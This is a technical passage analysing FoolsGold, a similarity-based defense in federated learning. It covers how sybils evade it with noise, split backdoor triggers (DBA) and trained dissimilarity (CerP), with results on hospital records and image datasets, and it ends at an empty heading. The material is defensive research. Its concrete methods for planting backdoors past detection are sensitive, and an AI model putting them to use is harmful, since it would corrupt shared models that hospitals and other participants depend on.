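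Random selection of rounds is more promising against the timing attack, because the sample may include an unusual number of poisoned rounds. But if sybils poison 10% of rounds and the server samples ten, at least half of the sample will be poisoned only about once in 600 tries. Randomness would mainly threaten an attacker who stays just below the threshold, more than one who leaves a safety margin.

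Fung and colleagues also mention other measures of similarity, including a rule that rejects clients whose updates resemble no other client's. They note that these methods need more assumptions about the attack. The rejection rule would catch sybils that make their updates dissimilar to everyone else's, but it would also reject honest clients with unusual data, whose updates FoolsGold weights most heavily.

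### A test with hospital records

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar tested how much noise it takes to defeat FoolsGold and several robust aggregation rules, so that they could compare these defenses with an identity check for hospitals. They divided 546,028 adult hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, among ten simulated hospitals. A small neural network with 4,225 parameters learned to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, based on seven variables such as age, type of insurance and the number of recorded diagnoses.

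The division was uneven. In one of the random partitions, the largest hospital had 12 times as many admissions as the smallest, and mortality ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. All hospitals took part in each of 50 rounds. In round 10, between 2 and 15 sybils joined them, making up 17% to 60% of all participants. Tertulino and colleagues used three kinds of sybils:

- Identical sybils all sent the same vector $v$ of random numbers.
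- Noisy sybils sent $v + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a different random vector for each sybil and about as long as $v$.
- Label-flipping sybils trained the current model on 5,000 real patient records with inverted labels, so that patients who had died counted as survivors and vice versa.

For noisy sybils, $\sigma$ corresponds to $r$ in the formula for independent noise. When $\sigma=1$, two sybils have an expected similarity of 0.5.

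FoolsGold gave every identical sybil a weight of 0 from the first round of the attack. Its AUC therefore stayed at 0.888, even at a 60% sybil share, compared with 0.889 without an attack. Plain averaging's AUC fell to 0.826 with two identical sybils and to 0.568 with five, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Five noisy sybils with $\sigma=1$ defeated FoolsGold. FoolsGold raised their share of the total weight from about a third in round 10 to 100% by round 26, which left the ten honest hospitals with no influence. The AUC fell to 0.464.

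The robust rules withstood these five sybils. Tertulino and colleagues told each rule the true number of sybils where it needed one, as far as the rule allowed, which is more than a real server would know. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all worked as long as sybils were a minority, whether these were identical, noisy or label-flipping. The rules differ more when there are ten sybils, half of all participants:

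| | Expected similarity of sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| Noisy, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Noisy, $\sigma=0.3$ | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Noisy, $\sigma=1$ | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |
| Label-flipping | – | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.892 |

No amount of noise defeated all three rules, but each rule failed against at least one kind of sybil. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can therefore choose a kind of sybil that defeats it.

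Krum's results change abruptly when identical sybils add even a little noise. Krum favors updates that are close together, and identical updates are at distance 0. But a random vector with 4,225 entries has a length of about 65, so even with $\sigma=0.1$ the updates of two sybils are about 9 apart, which is apparently farther than the honest hospitals' models were from each other. Krum's advantage against noisy sybils depends on how large the random vectors are, and sybils that add a little noise to smaller updates might still beat it.

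Label-flipping sybils sent similar updates, as FoolsGold assumes, because they started from the same global model and trained toward the same inverted goal. Together they never received more than 4% of the total weight. With ten sybils, FoolsGold kept an AUC of 0.892, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all fell below 0.2. This is strong evidence that FoolsGold works against sybils that train normally on flipped labels. Tertulino and colleagues did not test label-flipping sybils that also add noise.

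### When honest clients look more alike than sybils

Sybils with a similarity of 0.5 would normally keep about half their weight. In the hospital experiment they kept all of it, because the honest hospitals were even more similar to each other and FoolsGold divides every client's raw weight by the largest raw weight.

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between any two honest clients, 0.5 between any two sybils, and 0 between an honest client and a sybil. Pardoning then changes nothing, because clients within each group have the same highest similarity and the similarity between groups is already 0.

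| | Highest similarity | Raw weight | Rescaled weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest client | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Each sybil | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

For an honest client, the last step gives $\ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.5 \approx 0.09$. With ten honest clients and five sybils, the sybils have 84% of the total weight. If the honest clients' similarity rises slightly, to 0.82, their weight falls to 0 and the sybils have all the weight.

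Without the sybils, the division by the largest raw weight would have restored every honest client's weight to 1.

The final weights depend on the ratio of the raw weights, not on how similar the sybils are in absolute terms. If honest clients have a similarity of 0.98 and sybils have one of 0.95, their raw weights are 0.02 and 0.05, and their final weights are again 0.09 and 1. Sybils would need noise only 0.23 times as long as their common update to lower their similarity to 0.95. The honest hospitals were evidently less alike than the honest clients in this example, since FoolsGold still stopped sybils with a similarity of 0.92.

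Tertulino and colleagues attribute the hospitals' similarity to clinical patterns that their data share. The attack may have added to it. As the sybils pulled the model toward random numbers, every honest hospital's next update had to point back toward a useful model. This would have made the honest updates more alike, reducing their weight and letting the sybils pull harder. This feedback loop would fit the gradual rise in the sybils' share over 16 rounds. The simulation may also have made the reversal easier, because all ten hospitals' records came from one hospital system. Real hospitals with different patients and different ways of recording diagnoses might send less similar updates.

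Honest clients also become less similar during training. With IID data and equally large datasets, Wan and colleagues found that the highest cosine similarity between honest updates fell sharply toward 0 after several rounds. They attribute this to gradients shrinking as the model converges. The part of the gradient that clients share probably shrinks, while the random part from their batches remains. Late in training, honest clients' current updates might therefore be very different, and if a server compares only those, sybils would need much more noise to be less similar to each other than honest clients are.

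An update history loses this advantage because it keeps the early rounds. Suppose that each honest update is the sum of a common part and an individual random part, both of length 1, and that the common part disappears after ten rounds. After 50 rounds, two honest clients' current updates have a similarity of 0, but their histories still have a similarity of $100/(100+50) \approx 0.67$. A history exposes sybils with changing noise, but it can also make honest clients look more alike than they currently are. Tertulino and colleagues' version of FoolsGold compared histories, and the hospitals had already been training together for several rounds when the sybils joined.

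### How far the result applies to FoolsGold

In the hospital experiment's noisy attack, the sybils sent random numbers and did not aim for a particular error. Such untargeted attacks are outside FoolsGold's stated scope. The experiment is therefore better evidence that noise can make FoolsGold penalize honest clients than that an attacker can use noise to plant a chosen error. The best evidence for targeted attacks is still Fung and colleagues' own test on MNIST, in which paired noise succeeded when the server compared all parameters.

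Tertulino and colleagues also left out the weighting of parameters by importance. Including it would probably not have exposed the noisy sybils, because their common vector and their individual noise were equally strong in every parameter, so their similarity would have been about 0.5 on any reasonably large selection. But the weighting might have changed how similar the hospitals looked.

The random vectors were much larger than honest updates, and FoolsGold relies on a separate check to detect outsized updates. In the same study, capping every update at the median length in its round kept the AUC at 0.880 with ten identical sybils, without comparing directions. Adding this cap to FoolsGold might have weakened the feedback loop, but it could not have restored the weight of hospitals that already looked too similar, because FoolsGold's weights depend only on direction.

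In the introduction to their 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues write that FoolsGold can defend against attacks that use noise or timing. In the conclusion, however, they list both among the coordinated attacks that it does not defend against well, along with backdoors that an attacker divides among several clients.

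## Splitting one attack among clients that look different

Sybils that add noise all have the same task and only disguise it. An attacker can also give each sybil a different task, so that ordinary training makes their updates differ.

### A trigger in four pieces

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger, the pattern that activates a backdoor, among sybils. In their MNIST experiments, the trigger consists of four short white bars near the top-left corner, and the attacker wants the model to classify any image with all four bars as a 2. Each of four sybils adds a different bar to some of its images and labels those images as 2s. No client trains on the complete trigger, but the attacker uses it against the finished model.

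In a softmax classifier, the pieces add up because each pixel has its own parameter for each class. Training on one bar raises the parameters that connect that bar's pixels to the class "2". Suppose the model will mistake a certain 4 for a 2 if the score for "2" rises by 5, and each bar raises it by 2. One bar is not enough, but four raise the score by 8.

The sybils change the parameters of different pixels, so this part of their updates is perpendicular. Their updates still have something in common, because all four sybils teach the model to answer "2" for images of other digits. If the common part of each update has length $c$ and the individual part has length $d$, the similarity of two sybils is

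$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+d^2}$$

This is the formula for independent noise, with $r = d/c$. Unlike noise, which contributes nothing to the attack, the individual parts here plant the backdoor.

### DBA against FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues tested DBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small photos in 200 classes) and loan records. They used four sybils for the image datasets and three for the loan records. Each round had ten clients, including all the sybils. For comparison, they ran the attack with a single client that used the complete trigger, and kept the total number of trigger pixels about the same.

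On MNIST, DBA had an attack rate of 91.55% against FoolsGold by round 30, while the lone attacker had only 2.91%. DBA also did better and worked faster on the other two image datasets. On the loans, the backdoor succeeded quickly. Xie and colleagues also report the average weights that FoolsGold gave the attackers:

| | Each DBA sybil | DBA total | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
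| CIFAR-10 | 0.87, 0.26, 0.37, 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.88, 0.87, 0.34, 0.26 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Loans | 0.31, 0.31, 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.98 |

On MNIST, FoolsGold failed to detect the sybils, even though it could compare all four in every round. On CIFAR-10 and the loan data, it cut their total weight by more than half, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the sybils' shared target label. DBA still outperformed the lone attacker on those two datasets because the sybils' reduced weights added up to more than the lone attacker's weight.

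However, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of splitting. FoolsGold did not stop the lone attacker on MNIST, which kept its full weight but was only one client among ten, whereas DBA used four attackers. Xie and colleagues did not test four sybils that all use the complete trigger, which would have been the relevant comparison. Such sybils might also have evaded FoolsGold, since only 20 of the 64 images in each malicious MNIST batch carried a trigger, whereas the sybils in Fung and colleagues' backdoor test labeled every image as a 7.

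DBA succeeded more easily against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet when the data were more strongly non-IID. Xie and colleagues explain that diverse honest updates conceal the malicious ones. Another likely reason is that the sybils' correctly labeled data also differ more from one sybil to another, which increases $d$.

### More attackers or a better attack?

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the complete one. They then made this comparison in 875 training runs, most of them with four sybils among 100 clients and ten clients selected at random per round. On CIFAR-10, without a defense, they measured these changes in attack rate, in percentage points:

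| | Four sybils instead of one, complete trigger | Splitting the trigger among the four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, end of attack | +35.5 | -0.6 |
| ResNet-18, 100 honest rounds later | +36.0 | -9.6 |
| VGG-11, end of attack | +34.8 | -5.7 |
| VGG-11, 100 honest rounds later | +37.1 | -16.5 |

Most of DBA's advantage therefore comes from the additional attackers. Splitting can help if the pieces are far apart. With one bar in each corner of the image, the split trigger's attack rate on ResNet-18 was 16.6 points higher than that of the complete trigger after 100 honest rounds. (Xie and colleagues had found that corners were a bad choice, but in a different setting, where each sybil sent one scaled-up update.)

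Lian and colleagues also tested the pieces of the trigger separately. In models attacked with a split trigger, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models attacked with the whole trigger. DBA thus seems to plant several backdoors with the same target label rather than one backdoor in several parts. FoolsGold relies on the premise that sybils share one objective, but DBA's sybils each train on a different objective, even though they share an ultimate goal.

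### Sybils that train to look different

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, keep a single trigger and make dissimilarity part of the training objective. In their attack, CerP, the sybils exchange models during each round and train toward four aims:

- They classify ordinary data correctly and triggered data as the attacker wishes.
- They adjust the trigger so that the model learns it more easily.
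- They keep each sybil's model close to the one it would have without poisoned data.
- They make the sybils' models dissimilar.

If $w_i$ is sybil $i$'s model, $w_i^{\text{clean}}$ the model it would have without poisoning, and $\delta$ the trigger, the sybils minimize

$$\sum_i \left[ L_i^{\text{clean}}(w_i) + L_i^{\text{trigger}}(w_i,\delta) + \alpha \lVert w_i - w_i^{\text{clean}}\rVert \right] + \beta \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

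while keeping $\delta$ within a fixed distance of the original trigger. The two $L$ terms measure classification errors, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of staying close to the clean model and of looking different.

Lyu and colleagues tested CerP and three other attacks against 13 defenses with non-IID data. The server selected 20 clients per round, at most four of them malicious. These are the attack rates against FoolsGold on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, and on loan records:

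| | CIFAR-100 | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils with the same trigger | 72.73% | 0% |
| DBA | 0.44% | 0.85% |
| A Little Is Enough | 0.92% | 0% |
| CerP | 91.48% | 99.97% |

The model's accuracy was within a percentage point for all four attacks, so CerP's success did not come at the price of visible damage.

But the similarity term contributed almost nothing to this success. When Lyu and colleagues removed it, the attack rate on the loans fell from 99.97% to 99.96%. When they kept it but stopped adjusting the trigger, the attack rate fell to 0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack rate stayed above 99.5% when they removed either the similarity term or the trigger adjustment.

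The term has so little effect partly because, like SybilWall, it compares models instead of updates, so the part that all models share hides most of the differences. If the global model is ten times as long as the sybils' updates and perpendicular to them, two sybils with opposite updates still have models with a similarity of 0.98. Lyu and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so going from identical to opposite updates changes the objective by only a few millionths.

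Adjusting the trigger can indirectly make updates less similar. If the model already tends to give the attacker's answer when it sees the trigger, a sybil needs to change the model only slightly to plant the backdoor. Most of its update then comes from ordinary training on its own data, which differ from the other sybils' data. In the formula for two sybils' similarity, noise increases the individual part $d$, DBA moves much of the attack from $c$ to $d$, and CerP would reduce $c$.

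It is also possible that the adjusted trigger fools the model with hardly any help from the sybils. The attack rate would then be high even if FoolsGold gave them a weight of 0. Lyu and colleagues argue that a trigger is unlikely to work without poisoning, but they don't report how often the adjusted trigger succeeds on an unpoisoned model or what weights FoolsGold gave the sybils. Their results show that CerP defeats a system that uses FoolsGold, but not that it does so by making the sybils look dissimilar.

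### Why one goal allows many updates

In the hospital experiment, sybils that trained in the ordinary way on flipped labels sent similar updates, which gives FoolsGold's premise some support. But the attacker cares about what the final model does, and many different parameter changes can produce the same behavior.

Suppose a network has two hidden units that do nothing useful. One sybil trains unit A to respond to a trigger and connects it to the target class, and another sybil does the same with unit B. Either update would plant the same backdoor, but the two updates change different parameters, so their similarity is 0, including in the output layer.

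For small updates, a linear approximation makes this more general. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects the model's outputs on the triggered inputs, and let $b$ be the change in outputs that the attacker wants. An update $\Delta$ achieves it if

$$J\Delta = b$$

When there are more parameters than outputs to control, this equation normally has infinitely many solutions. Each is the shortest solution $\Delta^*$ plus a vector $n$ with $Jn=0$, which has no effect on those outputs. Two sybils can choose different vectors $n$, and if their vectors are opposite and have the same length as $\Delta^*$, the similarity between their updates is 0. Each update produces the desired change on its own, whereas noise added to a pair of updates generally has to cancel between them.

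Sybils that share an objective therefore produce similar updates only if they also train toward it in much the same way, and an attacker who controls their training can make them train differently.

### What looking different costs

Every solution to $J\Delta=b$ contains $\Delta^*$, so adding $n$ to make sybils' updates less similar weakens each sybil's attack if the server limits the length of updates. Adding noise has the same effect.

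For a group of sybils, there is a simple upper limit. If $m$ updates have a length of at most 1 and no two have a similarity above $s \geq 0$, then the length of their sum is at most

$$\sqrt{m + m(m-1)s}$$

because the squared length of the sum consists of $m$ squared lengths and $m(m-1)$ products between different updates. At $s=0.38$, FoolsGold normally leaves the sybils their full weight.

| Number of sybils | Identical updates | Similarity at most 0.38 | Similarity at most 0 |
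|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 62 | 10 |

These are the longest possible combined updates. To match 100 identical sybils, an attacker needs about 161 sybils whose similarity to one another is 0.38, or 10,000 whose updates are all perpendicular. The attack therefore takes fairly few extra sybils at FoolsGold's usual threshold, but a much stricter server could force the attacker to use many more. The limit applies only to the parameters that the server compares. If it compares only the output layer, the sybils can push together in earlier layers without raising the similarity it measures.

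Lian and colleagues' main experiments set no limit on the length of clients' updates, and how much splitting weakened the attack depended on how long the sybils trained. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, splitting lowered the attack rate of small convolutional networks by over 50 points when sybils went through their data twice per round. With six passes, the split trigger did at least as well as the complete one. An attacker can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage of splitting by training sybils longer instead of adding more clients.

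### Do the early results still hold?

Lyu and colleagues found that DBA's attack rate against FoolsGold was below 1% on both datasets, which does not support the claim that DBA generally evades FoolsGold. One of the datasets was loan records, on which Xie and colleagues had seen the backdoor succeed quickly. The two tests used different versions of the loan data and different shares of poisoned examples, so their results do not contradict each other outright.

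The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain because FoolsGold stopped DBA but not sybils that all used the same trigger, which should have been easier to detect. DBA could still work in this setting, since it reached 73.50% against a defense that adds noise to clients' models, about the same as the ordinary sybils. Lyu and colleagues suggest that splitting a trigger by hand makes sybils' models deviate more from honest ones, but FoolsGold does not penalize such deviation. Differences in how the two groups implemented FoolsGold may also matter.

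Lian and colleagues list SSRDBA, SATA and Improved DBA as three distributed attacks from 2025 whose evaluations included FoolsGold. None of these evaluations compared the split trigger with equally many sybils using the complete trigger, so even a high attack rate would not show that splitting defeated FoolsGold. Lian and colleagues did not run FoolsGold in their own experiments.

SSRDBA's design may even make detection easier. It gives sybils overlapping pieces of the trigger so that the attack still works when some sybils are absent. If each of four sybils holds two neighboring pieces, it shares one with each of two others, and the trigger-related parts of their updates have a similarity of about 0.5 instead of 0. In Lian and colleagues' version of this scheme, overlapping pieces raised the attack rate on CIFAR-10 by 13 to 14 points over separate pieces after 100 honest rounds. An attacker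 facing FoolsGold would have to balance that gain against the risk that the sybils' updates might get less weight for being similar.

### Defenses that don't compare sybils with each other

A server can also look for other signs of an attack. Lian and colleagues tested four such defenses on CIFAR-10 with DBA's original layout. They used Multi-Krum; a combination of clipping and noise; FLAME, which groups updates, limits their length and adds noise; and FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data.

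| | Attack rate, complete trigger | Attack rate, split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |

Splitting did not help the attacker against any of them. But only four of the 100 clients were sybils, so on average fewer than one took part in each round. Multi-Krum in particular depends on there being few attackers. CerP is also a harder test. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, its attack rate was 99.34% against Multi-Krum and 94.58% against FLTrust.

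The server can also try to repair the model after training, an approach that doesn't depend on how similar the sybils were. Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. With 100 clean images, it reduced attack rates to between 12% and 58% but lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. It suppressed the individual pieces as well as the whole trigger. The split trigger with its pieces in the corners had the highest attack rate after the repair, at 58.4%, compared with 35.4% for a complete trigger in the same layout.

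## What honest clients with similar data lose

FoolsGold may mistake two honest clients for sybils if they hold similar data, because their updates may also be similar. Sybils can evade detection by making their updates differ, but honest clients send whatever updates their data produce. Whether the two honest clients lose weight also depends on the other clients, because FoolsGold divides each client's raw weight by the largest raw weight.

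### Three similar clients and an unusual one

Suppose four honest clients all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. Each has a raw weight of 0.1. The server divides each weight by the largest one, which raises all four to 1. It then trains the model as it would without a defense, even though every client looks like a sybil.

Now suppose the fourth client has different data and a similarity of only 0.2 to each of the others. The other three are still each other's closest matches, so pardoning helps only the fourth client, whose similarity to them falls to $0.2 \times 0.2/0.9 \approx 0.04$.

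| | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Raw weight | Rescaled weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Fourth client | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

The model now learns only from the fourth client. More clients like the first three would not change this, since even 99 of them would all have a weight of 0.

The change from full weight to none happens over a fairly narrow range of similarities. If the fourth client's similarity to the others stays at 0.2, the weights are:

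| Similarity among the three | Final weight of each | Fourth client's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 100% |

It should be common for most honest clients to have similar data while a few differ. Three general hospitals in one city may treat similar patients, while a fourth treats only children. Most users of a phone keyboard may write in one language and a few in another. Branches of a bank may have similar customers, except one that lends to farmers. In each case, FoolsGold could build the shared model mainly from the updates of the clients that differ.

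The fourth client could also be a lone attacker. An equally weighted average would give it a quarter of the influence, while FoolsGold would give it all the influence and remove the clients whose updates would counteract it.

*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested backdoor attacks on models that classify graphs (networks of linked points). On the TRIANGLES dataset, using FoolsGold generally made a single malicious client's backdoor more successful. The model also did much worse at its ordinary task, because FoolsGold gave the honest clients low weights. The suggested explanation is that the lone attacker's updates looked unlike anyone else's. On the other datasets, FoolsGold made little difference to the attacks.

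### Two clients with the same class

Non-IID data protect honest clients only if almost every client's data differ from everyone else's. In most of Fung and colleagues' experiments, each class belonged to a single honest client, so no two honest clients had closely matching data.

Suppose an eleventh honest client joins the MNIST system with a second set of 1s. In the first round, the similarity between the two clients with 1s is the cosine similarity of their average images, which is close to 1. FoolsGold therefore gives both clients a weight of 0, and the model learns nothing about 1s. Because the model keeps getting 1s wrong, both clients keep pushing it in the same direction, and their updates probably stay similar. Adding the new client would lower accuracy from 91% to about 80%, because roughly 11% of the test images are 1s.

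*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) provides some evidence that honest clients with similar data send similar updates. In one experiment, each of 100 clients held images of a single MNIST digit. The researchers plotted the parts of the updates that belonged to the attacked digits and found that clients with the same digit clustered together, apart from the others. Many honest clients therefore had updates that closely matched those of other clients, even though the data were about as non-IID as they can be.

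In the same experiment, four of the ten clients that held 7s labeled them as 1s. Their updates formed a cluster very near that of the honest clients with real 1s. Pardoning barely helps those honest clients if they are as similar to one another as the attackers are.

### How a history makes honest clients look alike

The update history exposes sybils by averaging out the randomness of their batches, but it averages out the same randomness for honest clients. Suppose each honest update has three parts, all perpendicular to each other:

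- a common part of length 1, which reflects what the clients' data share
- an individual part of length $d$, which reflects what is peculiar to one client's data and points the same way in every round
- a random part of length 3, which changes with every batch

After $T$ rounds, the common part of a client's history has length $T$, the individual part has length $dT$ and the random part has length $3\sqrt{T}$. The similarity of two honest clients' histories is therefore

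$$\frac{1}{1+d^2+9/T}$$

| Length of individual part | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All of these clients look unrelated in any single round, but over time their histories come to reflect how similar their data are.

The first row repeats the earlier calculation for two sybils. In this simple model, FoolsGold cannot distinguish honest clients that draw from the same distribution from sybils that share a goal. If at least one client resembles no other client, the honest clients in the first row lose their weight as quickly as the two sybils did. By round 100, the honest clients in the second row have also lost all their weight, and those in the third row have a weight of about 0.6.

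Longer local training should have a similar effect within a single round, because a client that goes through all its data before reporting has already averaged over many batches. Fung and colleagues mostly had clients take one step on a small batch, which left enough randomness in the updates to tell honest clients apart. Honest clients with similar data would probably look alike sooner in a system that uses FedAvg with many local steps.

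A history keeps penalizing honest clients after the common part has disappeared from their current updates, but for less time when the updates are noisier. If the clients in the first row share no common part after round 10, the similarity of their histories falls to 0.18 by round 50, compared with 0.67 in the earlier example with less noise.

### Do honest updates look alike in practice?

Fung and colleagues argue that the randomness of SGD keeps honest clients distinguishable even when their data are IID. They support this with a picture of the histories of ten honest clients and five sybils on the face-recognition task after 3,000 rounds. The sybils' histories share a pattern that the honest clients' histories lack. But the picture does not show cosine similarities, and two histories that look different could still be similar enough for FoolsGold to reject both clients.

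Wan and colleagues compared honest updates from the same round and found that the highest cosine similarity between them was higher in early rounds, then fell toward 0, even with IID data. When even the most similar pair is near 0, a server that compares only current updates leaves every honest client at full weight. The measurements don't show what would happen if the server compared clients' update histories, which also include the early rounds.

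Wan and colleagues report that the distances between normalized updates shrank while the cosine similarities fell. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it has to grow when the similarity falls. They presumably normalized the updates in some other way.

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure-CHG* that cosine similarity becomes uninformative late in training. They assume that honest updates shrink toward zero and point in random directions, and that attackers imitate them. An update would then be about as likely to point away from the average update as toward it, whether an honest client or an attacker sent it. They call this "Late-stage Failure" and say it affects FoolsGold, among other defenses.

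The calculation is flawed because the average includes the client's own update, which pulls the average toward that client. With $K$ clients that send independent random updates of equal length, each update has a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ to the average, or 0.32 for ten clients. In a model with thousands of parameters, this similarity would almost never be negative. The broader conclusion can still be right, since an attacker who sends similar random updates would get about the same value.

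The argument does not carry over to FoolsGold, because FoolsGold compares clients with each other and not with the average. Honest clients that send independent random updates have pairwise similarities near 0, so none of them loses weight. Two sybils that push in the same direction are still highly similar, however short their updates are. Che and colleagues illustrate the failure with Multi-Krum, which relies on distances. With 20% malicious clients, Multi-Krum stopped working after about 20 rounds, and the attack rate averaged 41.97% over the next 30.

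The false positives that Fung and colleagues report have causes other than similar data among honest clients. On KDDCup99, the server penalized an honest client because it resembled a lone attacker, and the model became worse at predicting that client's class. According to the paper's general description of its settings, the server did not use clients' past updates, so this case shows only that an honest client can resemble an attacker within a single round.

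When Fung and colleagues compared only 1% of the MNIST classifier's parameters, honest clients seemed to collude, probably because the largest parameters belong to pixels that several digits use, so honest updates agree on them. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. One percent is 78 parameters, and if the entries were random, a client's closest match among nine others would typically have a similarity of about 0.17, too low to reduce its weight. With 0.1%, or eight parameters, chance alone would produce a closest match of about 0.5.

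Comparing too many parameters can also be a problem in deep networks. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* had one client train ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, first honestly and then with flipped labels. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, a cosine similarity of more than 0.9999. In the output layer, the angle was 69 degrees, a similarity of 0.36. Two honest clients would differ more, because this test used a single client with the same images both times. But if honest and poisoned updates can be nearly identical across the whole network, a server that compares all parameters may flag every client as a sybil.

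The evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies compare different things:

| | What they compare | Finding about honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues, KDDCup99 | Single-round updates of all clients | One resembled a lone attacker |
| Fung and colleagues, 1% of parameters | Single-round updates, few parameters | Several appeared to collude |
| Fung and colleagues, faces | Histories, IID data | Visible differences, no similarity values |
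| Wan and colleagues | Single-round updates, IID data | Highest similarity fell toward 0 |
| Che and colleagues | Single-round updates and their average, in theory | Late in training, they look like careful attackers |
| Tertulino and colleagues | Histories of hospitals | More alike than noisy sybils |

The last row is the clearest sign that honest clients' histories can be very similar in a realistic task, although all the records came from one hospital system. It is consistent with Wan and colleagues' result, because clients' current updates can be unrelated even when their histories are similar.

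### IID data can be easier than partial overlap

*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) lists FoolsGold as a defense that assumes non-IID data. FoolsGold can also work with IID data if honest clients are about equally similar to one another and sybils are even more similar. For example, if honest clients have a similarity of 0.5 and sybils have a similarity of 0.95, their raw weights are 0.5 and 0.05. Rescaling changes these to 1 and 0.1, and the logit step then leaves honest clients with full weight and sybils with none.

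Experiments in *FL-Defender* (2022) fit this explanation. With IID data and label-flipping attackers, FoolsGold generally ranked second to the paper's own defense, both in limiting the attack and in preserving accuracy on the attacked class. The median, the trimmed mean and plain averaging protected that class less well.

The risky case is uneven overlap, where some honest clients have close matches and others do not. This may partly explain why, in Fung and colleagues' first overlap test, accuracy on MNIST and Amazon fell with partial overlap but was good when every client held every class. Sybils were attacking throughout that test, so it does not isolate the harm from similarity among honest clients.

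### Accuracy and influence without an attack

Reducing a client's aggregation weight reduces its influence on the model but does not necessarily make the model less accurate. If three similar hospitals lose their weight, accuracy may hardly change as long as the remaining hospitals treat enough of the same kinds of patients. But the model may fail on a disease that only those three treat, and if the disease is rare, the failure may not show up in overall accuracy.

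In Fung and colleagues' tests without an attack, FoolsGold did not reduce accuracy on MNIST or VGGFace2, but each class belonged to one client. The hospital experiment is a better test of overlapping data because all ten hospitals predicted the same outcome from the same variables. FoolsGold caused no overall loss there without an attack. Its AUC was $0.889 \pm 0.007$, compared with $0.874 \pm 0.028$ for plain averaging (± gives the standard deviation over five runs with different random partitions).

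FoolsGold probably improved the model without detecting anything. As Fung and colleagues define it, FoolsGold ignores the number of records each hospital has, which would reduce the influence of the largest hospitals. Plain averaging weighted each hospital by its number of records, and in one partition the largest hospital had 19% of all admissions and the smallest 1.6%. Tertulino and colleagues found that averaging did poorly in two of the five partitions. They attribute this to hospitals overfitting their own data, which was worse in partitions where a few hospitals had most of the deaths. Like FoolsGold, the median ignores the number of records, and it reached an AUC of $0.893 \pm 0.002$ after an identity check had excluded all sybils.

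The AUC does not show whether some hospitals lost their influence. The hospitals may have been similar enough that rescaling restored most of their weights. Alternatively, a few may have dominated, with records that were sufficient for all ten, which would be plausible if the hospitals were really interchangeable parts of one system. The weights FoolsGold gave each honest hospital would show which happened.

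The AUC covers all hospitals together, so a failure at a single hospital could also go unnoticed. There were 11,801 deaths, but the partition guaranteed each hospital only 50. A hospital with 50 deaths would account for 0.4% of the total, so the model could rank all of that hospital's deaths badly with little effect on the overall AUC.

How much a hospital has to lose depends on how much it gains from plain averaging. Tertulino and colleagues compared the shared model trained this way with models that each hospital trained alone, testing both on that hospital's own patients. Over the five partitions, the shared model did better in 33 of 50 cases, with an average gain of 0.017 in AUC. In one partition, three hospitals with mortality below 1% gained between 0.05 and 0.08, while two with mortality near 10% gained almost nothing.

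Hospitals with few deaths thus depend on what the others contribute. If FoolsGold reduced the weight of the hospitals with many deaths because their updates were similar, those hospitals could use their own models instead with little loss of accuracy. The hospitals with few deaths might end up with a worse model even if they kept their full influence.

In their tests without an attack, Fung and colleagues and Tertulino and colleagues each ran FoolsGold at only one level of overlap between clients' data. A more informative experiment would increase the overlap in steps, both evenly and unevenly across clients, and report each client's weight and the model's accuracy for each client and class. Running it with and without FoolsGold's update history would show how much of any loss comes from the history.

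### Common data against rare data

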